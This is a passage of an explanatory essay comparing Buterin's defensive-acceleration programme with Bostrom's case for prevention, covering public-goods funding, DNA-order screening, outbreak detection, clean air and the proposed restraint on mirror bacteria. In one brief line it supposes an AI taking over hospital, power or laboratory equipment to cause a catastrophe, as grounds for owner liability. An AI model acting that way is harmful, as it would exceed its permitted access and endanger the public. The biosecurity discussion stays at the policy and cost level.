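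Whether strong defences in some fields make up for weak ones in others depends on how the fields are connected. If an attacker must get past three independent defences in turn, and each stops 90 per cent of attempts, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. If one defence turns out to be useless, the other two still limit successes to one attempt in 100. An invading army faces something like this, because it has to break communications, cross difficult ground and hold cities full of hostile people.

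Somebody who only wants to destroy can pick the field where defence is weakest and ignore the rest. If each of ten lines of research had a 5 per cent chance of producing an unstoppable weapon, there would be about a 40 per cent chance that at least one did. Excellent defences in the other fields would not lower that figure.

The cannon example also depends on having time to recover. In the fifteenth century, artillery began to knock down tall castle walls, and over the following decades engineers designed low, thick fortifications that could withstand it. Many towns fell in the meantime, but others learned from their defeats. Lessons from a pathogen that had already killed most people would come too late to save them. Strong cryptography would not help people with a fatal infection, though stored food and local power could mean fewer people starve when the infected stop working.

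Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours, noted that a programmer who finds a software flaw can fix it almost at once, but nobody can rewrite the human body to remove a weakness. Buterin answered that machines can be placed between people and threats. Digital wallets already warn their owners about suspicious payments, and air filters similarly protect people from viruses. This is a good answer for dangers that must pass through a barrier people control, but he left open how anyone would defend against far more advanced weapons, such as hostile nanotechnology.

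Buterin finds it quite plausible that mature technology will leave defenders in a reasonable position, but he expects the rapid change before then to be rough and does not know how much room for error there is. Bostrom's claim that differential development fails where destruction keeps its advantage also applies to that mature state. If Bostrom is right about even one technology whose harm cannot be undone, better defences elsewhere do not solve the problem, and somebody has to prevent its use. Buterin partly concedes this. He writes that defensive technology doesn't work in every field, and he told 80,000 Hours that it might become necessary to slow down particular sectors.

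### Who pays for protection

Even where a defence would work, people may not build enough of it, because markets undersupply public goods, as Nielsen points out. Suppose an air filter costs a café owner $500 a year, saves her $100 in sick days and saves each of her 100 regular customers $10. The filter is worth $1,100 in total, but she loses $400 by buying it unless customers notice and pay more. Decentralization makes the problem harder to solve, because companies often earn money by controlling something that others need. Buterin admits that removing such control points also removes many ways to make a profit.

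His own funding came from Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency whose makers gave him a large part of its supply in 2021. He passed much of it to CryptoRelief, an Indian Covid charity, which he expected to raise no more than about $25 million before the coins lost most of their value. CryptoRelief raised $470 million. More than half went to India's Covid response and improving its biomedical facilities, and another part went to Balvi, a fund for defences against airborne disease. Balvi insists that its projects be open source. It has paid for research on ultraviolet light that kills airborne germs, cheap tests, air filtering in India and Sri Lanka, and vaccines from groups such as PopVax.

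Buterin credits this money with improving knowledge of long Covid and advancing open-source vaccines. These gains are plausible, but he is assessing work he helped to fund, and his assessments do not show how many infections the filters or vaccines prevented. In 2025 he wrote that the leading projects in most d/acc fields, including vaccines, were still proprietary.

Entrepreneur First's programme instead looks for defences that somebody will buy. This could work well for computer security, since a hacked company bears much of the losses itself. It suits outbreak monitoring less well, because a warning is most useful when everyone gets it free.

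Governments have paid for some defences that had no ordinary market. In 2004 the United States created Project BioShield, with $5.6 billion over ten years to buy treatments and vaccines against biological and other attacks. The government cancelled the project's first big contract, worth $877 million for an anthrax vaccine, two years after signing it. The project also bought a safer smallpox vaccine. Much of the earlier stockpile had expired by 2022, when doctors used the vaccine against mpox, a related disease. Buterin estimates that the basic measures against pandemics would need at most $5 billion of public money, or about 60 cents per person worldwide.

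He has also worked on ways to share out money without a committee of experts. Quadratic funding, the method used by Gitcoin, adds money from a common pot to small donations. A project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If 100 people give $1 each, the total is $10,000, of which the pot supplies $9,900, whereas the pot adds nothing to a single donation of $100. The formula favours projects that many people value, but it assumes that donors act independently. Two conspirators who gave a billion dollars each would be entitled to two billion more from the pot. Buterin proposes limiting how much extra money any one pair of donors can generate, so that the most an attacker can extract grows only with the square of the number of accounts he controls.

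Quadratic funding can also become a popularity contest, in which obscure but essential work gets nothing. A newer scheme, deep funding, asks jurors only to compare two projects at a time, for example by judging which mattered more to a third. Buterin prefers such comparisons because he thinks people judge large totals badly. In one study, respondents offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000 or 200,000. AI models estimate the comparisons that no juror has made, and the scheme combines the models that agree best with the jurors.

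These mechanisms allocate money that must first be raised. Governments usually raise it through taxes, a central power that Buterin's programme can hardly do without. Liability law might also raise some of the money. Buterin suggests that if an AI takes over equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe, the equipment's owners should be liable. Hospitals, power companies and laboratories would then have a financial reason to secure their systems. This would work best for moderate disasters, since few firms could pay damages for a million deaths and courts could not collect them after civilization had collapsed.

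The word "defensive" can also be abused. Buterin says that when he recommends something to the Ethereum community, people change their behaviour by perhaps 10 per cent and spend the rest of their effort describing what they already do in his terms. Weapons makers could do the same. This makes him wary of military technology, where a company may join the field to help Ukraine and find its products used in a quite different war a year later. He thinks borderline cases do not discredit the principle, just as they do not discredit the idea of freedom. That is a fair philosophical point, but funders still have to decide which applications to reject.

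### Short deadlines and the 2026 essay

The criticism Buterin finds most compelling is that his defences may arrive too late. Fitting filters in most of the world's buildings could take decades, while some researchers expect dangerously capable AI within a few years. He replied in 2024 that he gave some weight to timelines of five, 50 and 500 years, and that people who want to buy time need something to do with it. By 2025 he thought this was not enough. He admitted that his first essay had offered no particular way to slow dangerous work. He now proposed liability and, if that proved too weak, a temporary pause on industrial AI hardware.

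Buterin's November 2026 essay *Contra Scott on SURA* criticises the blogger Scott Alexander but borrows a moral principle from him. Alexander distinguished symmetric weapons, such as violence, which serve good and bad people equally well, from asymmetric ones, such as logical argument at its best, which work better for the good. Buterin's preferred defences are asymmetric in much the same way, because they are more useful for protecting than for destroying. A secret lead in AI is symmetric, since any company can claim to be the responsible one. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports Buterin's warning that if several laboratories sought such a lead, each would see the others as a threat, and an arms race would follow.

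Buterin's alternative combines publicly available AI models, distributed defences, cryptographic checks and international oversight. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that he also wants to split up the weights of AI models, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Since 2023 he has moved somewhat towards prevention, from a general preference for good inventions to a hardware pause and then to international oversight. He describes his confidence in these views as medium, and thinks anyone more certain about the future of AI is crazy.

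### Fragility without an attacker

The risk researcher David Manheim gave a separate reason for resilience in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020). He argues that as a civilization becomes more complex and interdependent, it may become so fragile that it collapses without anybody drawing a black ball. Competition encourages this fragility, because keeping spare stock and second suppliers raises a company's costs.

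The risk of failure adds up when a system depends on many inputs. If a food system needs 500 separate inputs, each with a one in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year, there is a 39 per cent chance that at least one will fail. With an independent backup for every input, the chance that some input and its backup both fail is about one in 2,000. Real backups are rarely independent, since one war or power cut can stop both suppliers, so spreading them across regions and technologies matters as much as their number.

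Policing does nothing against this kind of collapse, because there is nobody to arrest. Local power, food stocks and repair skills would help, and they would also reduce deaths after a deliberate attack. Manheim's hypothesis therefore gives even someone who doubts that black balls exist a reason to support Buterin's physical defence. It supports acceleration less clearly, because a pocket air tester that relies on software updates and imported chips adds to the dependence that worries Manheim, and local production usually costs more than buying from the cheapest foreign supplier.

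### Where the camps agree

Buterin calls d/acc a rebranding of differential technological development with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values, so both camps want protective technology developed first. Balvi has paid for two of the steps Bostrom recommends, air filters and outbreak monitoring, including EPIWATCH, which searches public data for early signs of an epidemic.

Bostrom and Buterin differ over what to prepare in case protection comes too late. Bostrom would consider building the means of surveillance in advance. Buterin fears that once such a system exists, people will fight to control it and use it for purposes that nobody agreed to. His own proposed pause on AI hardware would also be a means of control, though it would apply only to industrial machines. Much like Bostrom's surveillance system, it would go unused until a crisis.

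## Engineered pandemics: screening, detection and clean air

Bostrom's fears are most serious for contagious viruses used as weapons, because a single release might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Buterin's kind of defence also has its best chance against them, because a virus has to pass from person to person before it can do much harm, and people can interrupt that spread. Companies that sell DNA can refuse dangerous orders, sequencing can reveal an outbreak early, and clean air, masks and vaccines can slow transmission.

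### Esvelt's plan

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, combined all of these in a single plan, *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022). He predicted that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would have access to the information needed to start a pandemic alone. AI may make this happen sooner. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

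"Delay" is the preventive part. Esvelt wants every DNA supplier to screen its orders, a treaty against experiments that test whether a virus could cause a pandemic, and liability rules that make laboratories insure against catastrophe. "Detect" means sequencing all the genetic material in samples from places such as airports and sewers, so that a virus can be noticed as it spreads even if nobody has a test for it. "Defend" means protective equipment for essential workers and lamps that kill germs in the air. According to a summary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum by a user named Jeremy, the goal of defence is to eliminate the virus while keeping food, water, power, policing and health care going.

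Esvelt's plan needs less central control than Bostrom's Panopticon, because governments would watch purchases and viruses instead of people. But it still needs governments, because banning experiments and making every company screen its customers requires the power to punish those who refuse.

### Checking DNA orders

When a laboratory orders DNA, the seller can use software to compare the sequence with databases of genes from dangerous organisms. Most orders clear the software without delay, and staff look into the ones it flags. The seller can also check the customer's identity and whether they have a plausible scientific reason for the order.

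This makes DNA orders a chokepoint, like enriched uranium. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), written by staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio for the think tank Institute for Progress, describes a comparison with more than 200 other possible points of intervention, from pipettes to safety cabinets, none of which looked as promising. A seller can see what a buyer wants from a DNA order but can't infer a buyer's intentions from the purchase of a pipette. There are also only about 200 companies that sell gene-length DNA, 33 per cent of them in China, 25 per cent in the United States and 11 per cent in the European Union.

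The comparison with uranium is limited because physics keeps uranium hard to enrich, while DNA is getting cheaper and easier to make. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), who run Sentinel Bio's programmes, concede that screening, which they have long championed, could become less robust than they had hoped, and say they would then give it a lower priority. A funder has little reason to admit this unless it takes the possibility seriously.

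### The law in late 2026

The United States has the most detailed rules. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy that replaces a 2024 framework under which suppliers simply declared that they screened orders. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test suppliers itself. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose all federal funding for up to five years, and the breach can count against the whole university. The policy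 takes full effect in October 2027.

The policy does not bind privately funded laboratories or the companies that sell only to them. Because it is an executive policy, a later president can change it, and NIST has to do the work it assigns only if it has the money. NTI wants Congress to combine two bills that would cover every supplier in the American market. The idea has unusually wide support. The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signatories of an open letter supporting it, along with leaders of American companies that make DNA.

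Biologists who have worked on the problem welcomed the policy with reservations. 王方 (2026), recounting reporting by *Science* in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford, who considers the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts NIST will have the funds. Esvelt says the policy will make misuse harder and hopes it will lead companies to screen all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins calls screening one tool among many and would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help whether a pandemic is natural or deliberate.

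The European Union has no binding rule yet, but the European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, which would also cover the machines that make DNA. Full negotiations between the EU's institutions had not begun when the law firm Arthur Cox reviewed the proposal in *Bridging the gap*. Britain has had voluntary guidance since October 2024, and The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reported in August that ministers were considering a law.

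*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that American rules may lead foreign suppliers to screen to keep access to the American market. This has already happened at least once. IFP describes a German company that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants.

### How much of the market do companies screen?

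Nobody knows how much of the world's synthetic DNA is screened. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen, has said since 2009 that they hold about 80 per cent of the world market. According to RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026), nobody has verified this. The report also cites a map of 1,000 DNA companies in 81 countries. Of these companies, 69 are known to screen, 16 are known not to, and the practices of the rest are unknown.

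Both figures could be roughly right, because a few large firms make most of the sales. RAND cites an estimate that five companies, all members of the consortium, earn 45 to 50 per cent of the world's gene synthesis revenue. Revenue share indicates how many ordinary customers are screened, but how easily someone can avoid screening depends on how many suppliers don't screen.

IFP modelled how the benefit of screening changes with coverage, measured by the share of companies rather than sales. Going from 10 to 20 per cent achieved almost nothing, and the benefit rose quickly only above 50 or 60 per cent. IFP wants 80 per cent by 2030. Laws in the United States and the EU alone would cover only 36 per cent of the companies that sell gene-length DNA, which on this model would achieve little. Adding China would bring the total to about 70 per cent, so American and European policy depends heavily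 on China, although some leading Chinese suppliers already screen voluntarily.

### Does one unscreened supplier defeat it?

Critics often object that attackers can order from whichever supplier screens least. IFP argues that partial screening can still deter them, and compares it to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities that introduced LoJack, though fewer than 2 per cent of cars had it, because thieves could not tell which ones did. Similarly, an attacker who doesn't know which companies screen risks alerting the police with every order.

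If 80 per cent of suppliers screened orders and their checks succeeded 90 per cent of the time, which are IFP's targets, the chance of stopping an order placed at random would be 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent. If refused buyers faced no consequences and tried again, nearly half would succeed by their second attempt. If the police stopped half of the buyers after each refusal, 44 per cent would eventually succeed, and if they stopped nine in ten, 30 per cent would. Refusing orders without reporting them therefore gives fairly little protection. Before the new American policy, RAND found that European suppliers had no established channel for reporting a suspicious order outside their own consortium, and did not know what happened after a report.

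Even at its best, then, this system would cut the number of successful purchases by a factor of three or four. By Bostrom's reasoning about powers of ten, a cut of that size removes only about 9 to 18 per cent of the risk. Deterrence could raise this figure, because some people would never try to buy. Screening is still worth having if it costs little, but it is not enough on its own.

IFP puts the cost of checking a customer at $1.18 with AI help and $14.04 with a human reviewer, on orders that typically cost $70 to $210. RAND also counts the cost of research that screening delays or drives abroad. It estimates that compulsory screening in the EU would bring net benefits of about €4.6 billion a year, with €6 of benefit for every euro spent. That implies costs of nearly €1 billion a year, about as much as Europeans now spend on synthetic DNA and RNA, though RAND considers its cost estimates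 conservative. It estimates net benefits of about €1.1 billion a year from linking screening to EU research grants, and €193 million from voluntary guidance.

These sums depend on guesses about how often rare disasters happen. IFP says there is no known case of anyone building a biological weapon from synthetic DNA, so the rate cannot be estimated from past cases. Sentinel Bio, which campaigns for screening, helped pay for the RAND study. But a billion euros is about two euros per European, and a disaster would not have to be very likely to justify spending that.

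Covid-19 provides almost no evidence about whether screening DNA orders works. One leading explanation of its origin is that the virus jumped from animals to people, which screening cannot prevent.

### Spotting an outbreak early

Most wastewater monitoring tests for particular known viruses. In 2025 the American wastewater programme covered about 40 per cent of the population and cost about $125 million a year, or 37 cents per American. The administration proposed cutting that to $25 million. From September 2021 another American programme asked passengers arriving at airports for nasal swabs, but only about one in ten of those eligible agreed. The programme found two new forms of the Omicron variant, one 7 days and the other 43 days before anyone else in the country reported them.

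Detecting a virus that nobody has seen before requires a broader method. Laboratories can sequence all the genetic fragments in a sewage sample and look for any that become more common week after week. This is difficult because nearly all the fragments come from bacteria. Suppose that when 1 per cent of a city's people have caught a respiratory virus in the past week, one fragment in 100 million comes from it. (Estimates for real viruses vary by a factor of ten or more in either direction.) Sequencing a billion fragments a week would then turn up about ten from the virus, which might be enough to raise an alarm.

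If cases double every three days and it takes a week to ship, sequence and analyse a sample, the share of the city infected would grow from 1 per cent to 5 per cent before anyone heard the alarm. Sequencing ten times as many fragments would catch the virus at 0.1 per cent, ten days earlier. At bulk prices of one or two thousand dollars per billion fragments, this would cost between half a million and a million dollars a year for each site, plus staff. Cutting a week from the laboratory's turnaround would gain nearly as much time. If the city has a large airport and the virus arrived there first, the share of the whole country infected would be much lower than the share of the city.

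Covid-19 tested both detection and response. In June 2020 Italian scientists reported traces of the virus in stored sewage samples taken in Milan and Turin on 18 December 2019, two months before doctors recognised that it was spreading in Italy. Nobody had been looking for it at the time. But even after China published the genome on 11 January 2020 and the World Health Organization declared an emergency on 30 January, most Western governments did little until March. More sensors would not have shortened that delay, and an outbreak that doubles every three days grows about 16,000-fold in six weeks.

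American researchers still think detection is poor. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats the pandemic as a stress test of existing monitoring systems and tries to explain why they failed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls the American system "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain classes of threat. In July, the British government announced a new approach to biological surveillance in the Cabinet Office's 2026 progress report on the *UK Biological Security Strategy*.

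Distributed detection suits Buterin's programme well because universities, airports and cities can each run their own sequencing and compare results. It also uses sewage samples, which reveal little about any one person. But an alarm protects people only if they already have defences to use when it sounds.

### Clean air, masks and vaccines

Filters and ventilation dilute the virus that an infected person breathes out. In a well-mixed room, the concentration of virus settles at a level inversely proportional to the rate of removal. Suppose fresh air, settling and natural decay together clear the virus from the equivalent of two roomfuls of air an hour. A filter that cleans four more roomfuls raises the total to six, so everyone breathes in a third as much virus. Infections fall by less than two thirds, because a filter does little to protect two people talking face to face.

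The best field evidence comes from schools:

- In Georgia, in the United States, elementary schools that improved ventilation in late 2020 had 39 per cent fewer Covid cases than schools that did not, and those that also filtered the air had 48 per cent fewer.
- In the Italian region of Marche, researchers compared about 10,000 classrooms and found roughly 75 per cent less infection in the 316 that had mechanical ventilation, with more benefit at higher airflow.

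Neither was randomised, and schools that fix their air may differ in other ways. Randomised trials have been smaller and less encouraging. In an Australian trial, care-home residents had fewer respiratory infections when their bedrooms had air filters, but the difference could have been due to chance. People also catch viruses in dining rooms and corridors, so a trial that cleans the air in one room underestimates the effect of cleaning it throughout a building. Clean air probably cuts transmission substantially, but nobody has measured its effect across a whole town.

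Four or five furnace filters taped to a household fan cost less than $100 and clean about 1,000 cubic metres of air an hour, enough to change the air in a classroom five times. American non-residential buildings have about 9 billion square metres of floor. With ceilings three metres high, cleaning all that air five times an hour would take 135 million such boxes, costing about $13.5 billion, or $40 per American. Buterin thinks $5 billion of public money would cover the basic measures against pandemics, but that would pay for little more than a third of the boxes. People would also have to replace the filters at least once a year, and they tend to switch noisy fans off. Including homes would raise the estimate, while counting the ventilation that buildings already have would lower it.

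Far-ultraviolet lamps are quieter than fans and emit light at about 222 nanometres, which kills microbes but hardly penetrates the outer layer of human skin. In a room-sized test chamber, five lamps cut airborne bacteria by 98 per cent. This was equivalent to 184 air changes an hour, far more than fans could achieve. The lamps cost from a few hundred to a few thousand dollars each and produce some ozone, and no large trial has yet shown that they prevent infections in ordinary buildings.

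The protection masks give depends on their fit and on whether people wear them. A trial with about 340,000 adults in Bangladeshi villages promoted and gave away masks, which raised the share of people wearing one properly from 13 to 42 per cent. Confirmed symptomatic infections fell by about 9 per cent. A well-fitted respirator protects much better, and American workplace rules assume that it lets in no more than a tenth of airborne contaminants. Reusable rubber respirators cost about $30 and last for years, so giving one to each of the 55 million Americans in essential jobs would cost about $1.7 billion. This is the most cost-effective part of Esvelt's plan, and it requires no refitting of buildings.

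Vaccines are the strongest defence but also the slowest. The first volunteer received a Covid vaccine 66 days after the genome was published, but the first approval after a full trial took nearly eleven months. By one estimate, vaccines saved more than 14 million lives in their first year of use, but IFP notes that low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage. Vaccine developers now aim to produce a new vaccine in 100 days, but Esvelt told 80,000 Hours that even this would be much too slow for some outbreaks. The Omicron variant infected half of Europe and a quarter of the United States within 100 days of its first sequencing.

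A virus that doubles every three days would go from one case to 8 billion in 99 days if nothing slowed it. If clean air and masks lengthened the doubling time to ten days, one case would become about a thousand in the same period. Even if such measures don't stop an epidemic, they can therefore hold it back until a vaccine arrives.

### Testing the 2042 scenario

In *d/acc*, Buterin imagines an outbreak in which these defences are used together. Wastewater monitoring and public analysis of social media have already caught two earlier outbreaks and stopped them completely. When the third arrives, instructions for making a vaccine in any modern medical facility are due within weeks, but filtered air, pocket testers, masks and staying at home end the outbreak before they arrive.

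The standard way to check such a story is the reproduction number R, the average number of people each case infects. If R is above 1 the outbreak grows, and if it is below 1 the outbreak shrinks. Separate measures multiply. Suppose R starts at 3, roughly its value for the original Covid virus. Clean air that removes 40 per cent of transmission leaves 60 per cent, and changed behaviour that removes half of the rest leaves 50 per cent of that:

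3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9

Each case now infects 0.9 others on average, so the outbreak shrinks. If half of the buildings lack clean air, and people would otherwise catch the virus equally often in both kinds of building, clean air removes only 20 per cent of transmission. Each case then infects 3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.2 others on average, and the outbreak grows.

The table shows what happens to 1,000 new cases over two months, if each round of infection takes five days and people do not become immune:

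| Situation | R | New cases per round after two months |
|---|---|---|
| Changed behaviour only | 1.5 | 130,000 |
| Half the buildings have clean air | 1.2 | 8,900 |
| Half have it, chosen so that 80 per cent of transmission happens there | 1.02 | 1,300 |
| All buildings have clean air | 0.9 | 280 |
| All have it, but R starts at 8 | 2.4 | 36 million |

Crowded restaurants, schools and clinics are better places to install the first filters than half-empty offices. Who uses which buildings also matters. If the people without clean air mostly mix with one another, R among them stays near 1.5 whatever happens elsewhere in town.

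The table also shows that Buterin's ending is optimistic. At an R of 0.9, the outbreak is still going after two months. To get from 10,000 cases to none in that time, R would have to be below about 0.5, which means removing more than 80 per cent of transmission. If only 60 per cent of people follow the protocol, as in his story, they have to cut their own transmission by more than 80 per cent to halve the total. A slow decline is still a success, because at an R of 0.9, 10,000 cases lead to about 90,000 more before the outbreak dies out, which is comparable to a bad winter in one city and far smaller than a pandemic.

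Distancing, masks and closed borders in 2020 left Covid-19 spreading in most countries, but influenza, for which R is usually about 1.3, almost vanished. Laboratories have not confirmed a case of one influenza lineage, B/Yamagata, since March 2020. Halving transmission cuts an R of 1.3 to 0.65, below the threshold of 1 needed for sustained spread, but cuts an R of 3 only to 1.5. Whether moderate hardening is enough therefore depends on the virus, and an attacker would have no reason to choose one that spreads poorly.

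### What to build first

Supporters of hardening argue that filters work on any airborne virus, and that nobody has to report a customer to the police or keep a list of suspects. Clean air also offsets some of its cost every winter by reducing sick days, whereas a screening system that has worked perfectly for twenty years looks the same as one that was never needed. Supporters add that screening covers only one route to a pandemic and does not prevent natural ones.

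People who would put prevention first can accept all of this and reply that the American screening rules take full effect in October 2027, while cleaning the world's indoor air would take far longer. For a great many homes, buses and crowded markets, no one has a plan to do it. They can also argue that it is hard to see what would get filters installed if Covid-19 did not. The pandemic killed millions, governments learned that the virus was airborne, and schools had emergency money to spend on ventilation, but most countries still have no compulsory standard for clean air in public buildings.

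Hardening would be enough only if it kept R below 1 for the worst virus someone could release, in poor countries as well as rich ones, before many people were able to release it. Screening would be enough only if nearly every supplier checked its orders, the police followed up on suspicious ones, and attackers still could not avoid using synthetic DNA. Neither set of conditions looks likely to hold for long. But the measures help one another, since screening reduces the number of outbreaks a partly hardened city faces, and slower spread leaves time for a vaccine. They are also close to independent, because DNA order checks and air filters share almost nothing that could make both fail at once.

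That argument favours spending on clean air, the layer that gets the least support. Efforts to stop a virus before it starts have laws, deadlines and the backing of AI companies, though IFP counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work on this full-time. Clean air has voluntary standards and a few charities such as Balvi. In October 2026 the British government announced an institute that will use AI to strengthen the country against biological threats. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) puts its funding at up to £300 million from public funds and companies. That is about £4 per person in Britain, a small fraction of what even the taped-together filters would cost.

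## Mirror bacteria: stopping before the invention

Air filters and masks help against a virus because it must keep spreading to new people. Some biologists fear that mirror bacteria could also grow in soil, rivers, livestock and crops, where nobody can install a filter. No one has made mirror bacteria yet, and these biologists argue that no one should. Bostrom expects giving up lines of research in this way to offer little general protection.

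### What it would be

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life uses almost exclusively one form of each. Cells build their proteins from left-handed amino acids, and their DNA and RNA from right-handed sugars. The chemistry should work equally well the other way round, so a bacterium made entirely of mirror molecules ought to live and divide much as an ordinary one does. The *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria* (2024) concludes that it could not evolve from existing life, so somebody would have to build it. RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) estimates that scientists might manage this in 10 to 30 years.

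The danger would come from contact between mirror bacteria and ordinary life. An immune cell usually detects a microbe when one of the microbe's molecules fits a receptor on the cell, and a mirror molecule would probably not fit, just as a left hand does not fit a right-handed glove. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, explain that a mirror bacterium would probably fail to trigger the body's first immune response. The slower response, which produces most antibodies, relies on the first. Two rare inherited disorders that disable parts of this system kill 40 per cent or more of patients despite aggressive treatment, and a mirror bacterium would probably evade more of the system than either disorder disables.

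The mechanisms ordinary germs use to invade the body would probably not work in mirror form. Cooper and Sweere think the bacterium would be dangerous anyway, because it would only need to multiply faster than it dies. It could get in through a cut and live on nutrients that have no handedness. Even if it divided only once a day, one cell would have about a trillion descendants after 40 days if nothing killed them.

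The same reasoning applies outdoors. Viruses kill more bacteria than anything else does, and they could not reproduce inside a mirror cell. Single-celled predators might swallow the cell but could not digest it. It would grow slowly for lack of food, but with so few enemies it might still spread and displace microbes that soils and crops need.

### The warning

In December 2024, 38 scientists set out these fears in *Science*. They included two Nobel laureates, Jack Szostak and Greg Winter, the genome pioneer Craig Venter, and Kevin Esvelt, who devised the "delay, detect, defend" plan for pandemics. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, one of the leading authors, had been working towards a mirror cell herself.

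They argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that the bacteria would be safe, and that funders should refuse to support the attempt. According to IFLScience, they wanted to prohibit research with that goal. They did not ask anyone to stop making individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and which drug companies value because the body breaks them down slowly. One signatory, the biochemist Michael Kay, said there was not enough information to estimate the risk definitively.

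Scientists had already raised the danger in the same journal in 1992, with little effect. Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror* that the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million in 2019 to a group that hoped to design, build and "safely deploy" mirror cells, and that public funders in China and Europe supported related work.

Some enthusiasts had counted safety among mirror life's attractions. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* (2026) reports that the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis proposed in their book *Regenesis* that mirror life would be a contained system, because it would not interact with other life. Church later signed the warning. This complicates Bostrom's hope that inventions have a texture that hints at their colour. Experts had noticed that mirror life would not interact normally with other life, but for years some of them found this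 reassuring. A detailed 299-page study of what it would mean for immune systems and ecosystems changed their minds.

### What funders and governments did

Meetings followed in Paris, Manchester, Tokyo and Washington. In February 2025, participants at a biotechnology conference in Asilomar, California, signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly showed it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Several American funders, including Renaissance Philanthropy, announced that they would not fund research aimed at mirror organisms. Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

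Governments have mostly asked for advice. The UK Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025), which is not government policy, summarises a meeting of experts who wanted a clear line between mirror molecules and anything that can copy itself, since a ban on both could end useful work on medicines. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* proposes a global forum to agree on "red lines". In February 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative and a Chinese arms control association jointly declared that nobody should ever create mirror organisms. The declaration matters because China has some of the most advanced laboratories in the field.

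None of these statements is binding. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Ireland that he was disappointed that the major scientific bodies had not at least declared a moratorium on work that leads directly to mirror life, which he considers an uncontroversial request. BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) reports that a ban under the Biological Weapons Convention was still only an idea in July 2026. It also reports that no group is known to be trying to make a mirror organism, which we would expect if the restraint is working, but also if a group were working in secret.

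### Would it really be so dangerous?

David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, doubts the warning about mirror bacteria. He told BBC Science Focus that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, that several common antibiotics should still work, and that chemists could fairly easily make mirror versions of others. He expects the risk to be far smaller than that from drug-resistant germs. Other critics point out that the sugars on the surface of cells vary in handedness between species, so the immune system may detect mirror bacteria more easily than the warning implies.

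Some evidence supports Perrin. The anthrax bacterium has a coat of right-handed amino acids, and an experimental vaccine made from that material produced antibodies against it. Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, conclude that the immune system would not be completely defenceless. But they think the part of the response that depends on cutting up a microbe's proteins would probably fail, and they would not want to rely on the rest.

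The two sides disagree less about antibiotics than they seem to. Cooper and Sweere agree that two existing families of drugs should work, while early computer simulations by Fady's think tank suggest that most others would not. The main question is whether the drugs would cure anybody. Antibiotics normally work together with the patient's immune system, and people with badly damaged immune systems can die of infections even on potent drugs.

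Researchers can settle some of this without making a mirror bacterium, for instance by testing how immune cells react to mirror molecules. The think tank offers grants for such work. But the British expert meeting noted that many of the risks would remain unclear unless somebody created mirror life, which nobody could safely undo.

This uncertainty hardly affects the case for restraint, because even if Perrin is right, giving up the organism means losing only one possible way of manufacturing mirror proteins. If the signatories are right, it prevents the loss of a large share of the world's people, animals and plants. Imperiale and Casadevall reach the same conclusion with three questions that they first devised for experiments on dangerous viruses: whether the work addresses an important need, whether suitable experts have weighed its risks, and whether researchers can minimise those risks.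 Most mirror molecules pass, but mirror organisms fail on the third question and also on the first, because there are safer ways to get the same products.

### The argument over where to stop

Ting Zhu of Westlake University in Hangzhou, whose laboratory is among the leaders in the field, accepts in *Nature* (Zhu, 2025) that a ban on creating dangerous organisms should be uncontroversial. But he opposes halting research on mirror molecules because he considers the danger very distant. His group needed nearly four years to make a single mirror protein of about 470 amino acids, and nobody has yet assembled even an ordinary self-replicating cell from separate parts.

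Zhu would wait to regulate until somebody builds an ordinary cell from its parts. He argues that there will still be time then, because a mirror version would be much harder to build. Sebastian Oehm, a signatory who co-founded a company working on mirror proteins, would draw the line earlier. He reasons that if the line lies just short of the disaster, a small breach is enough to put the world at risk.

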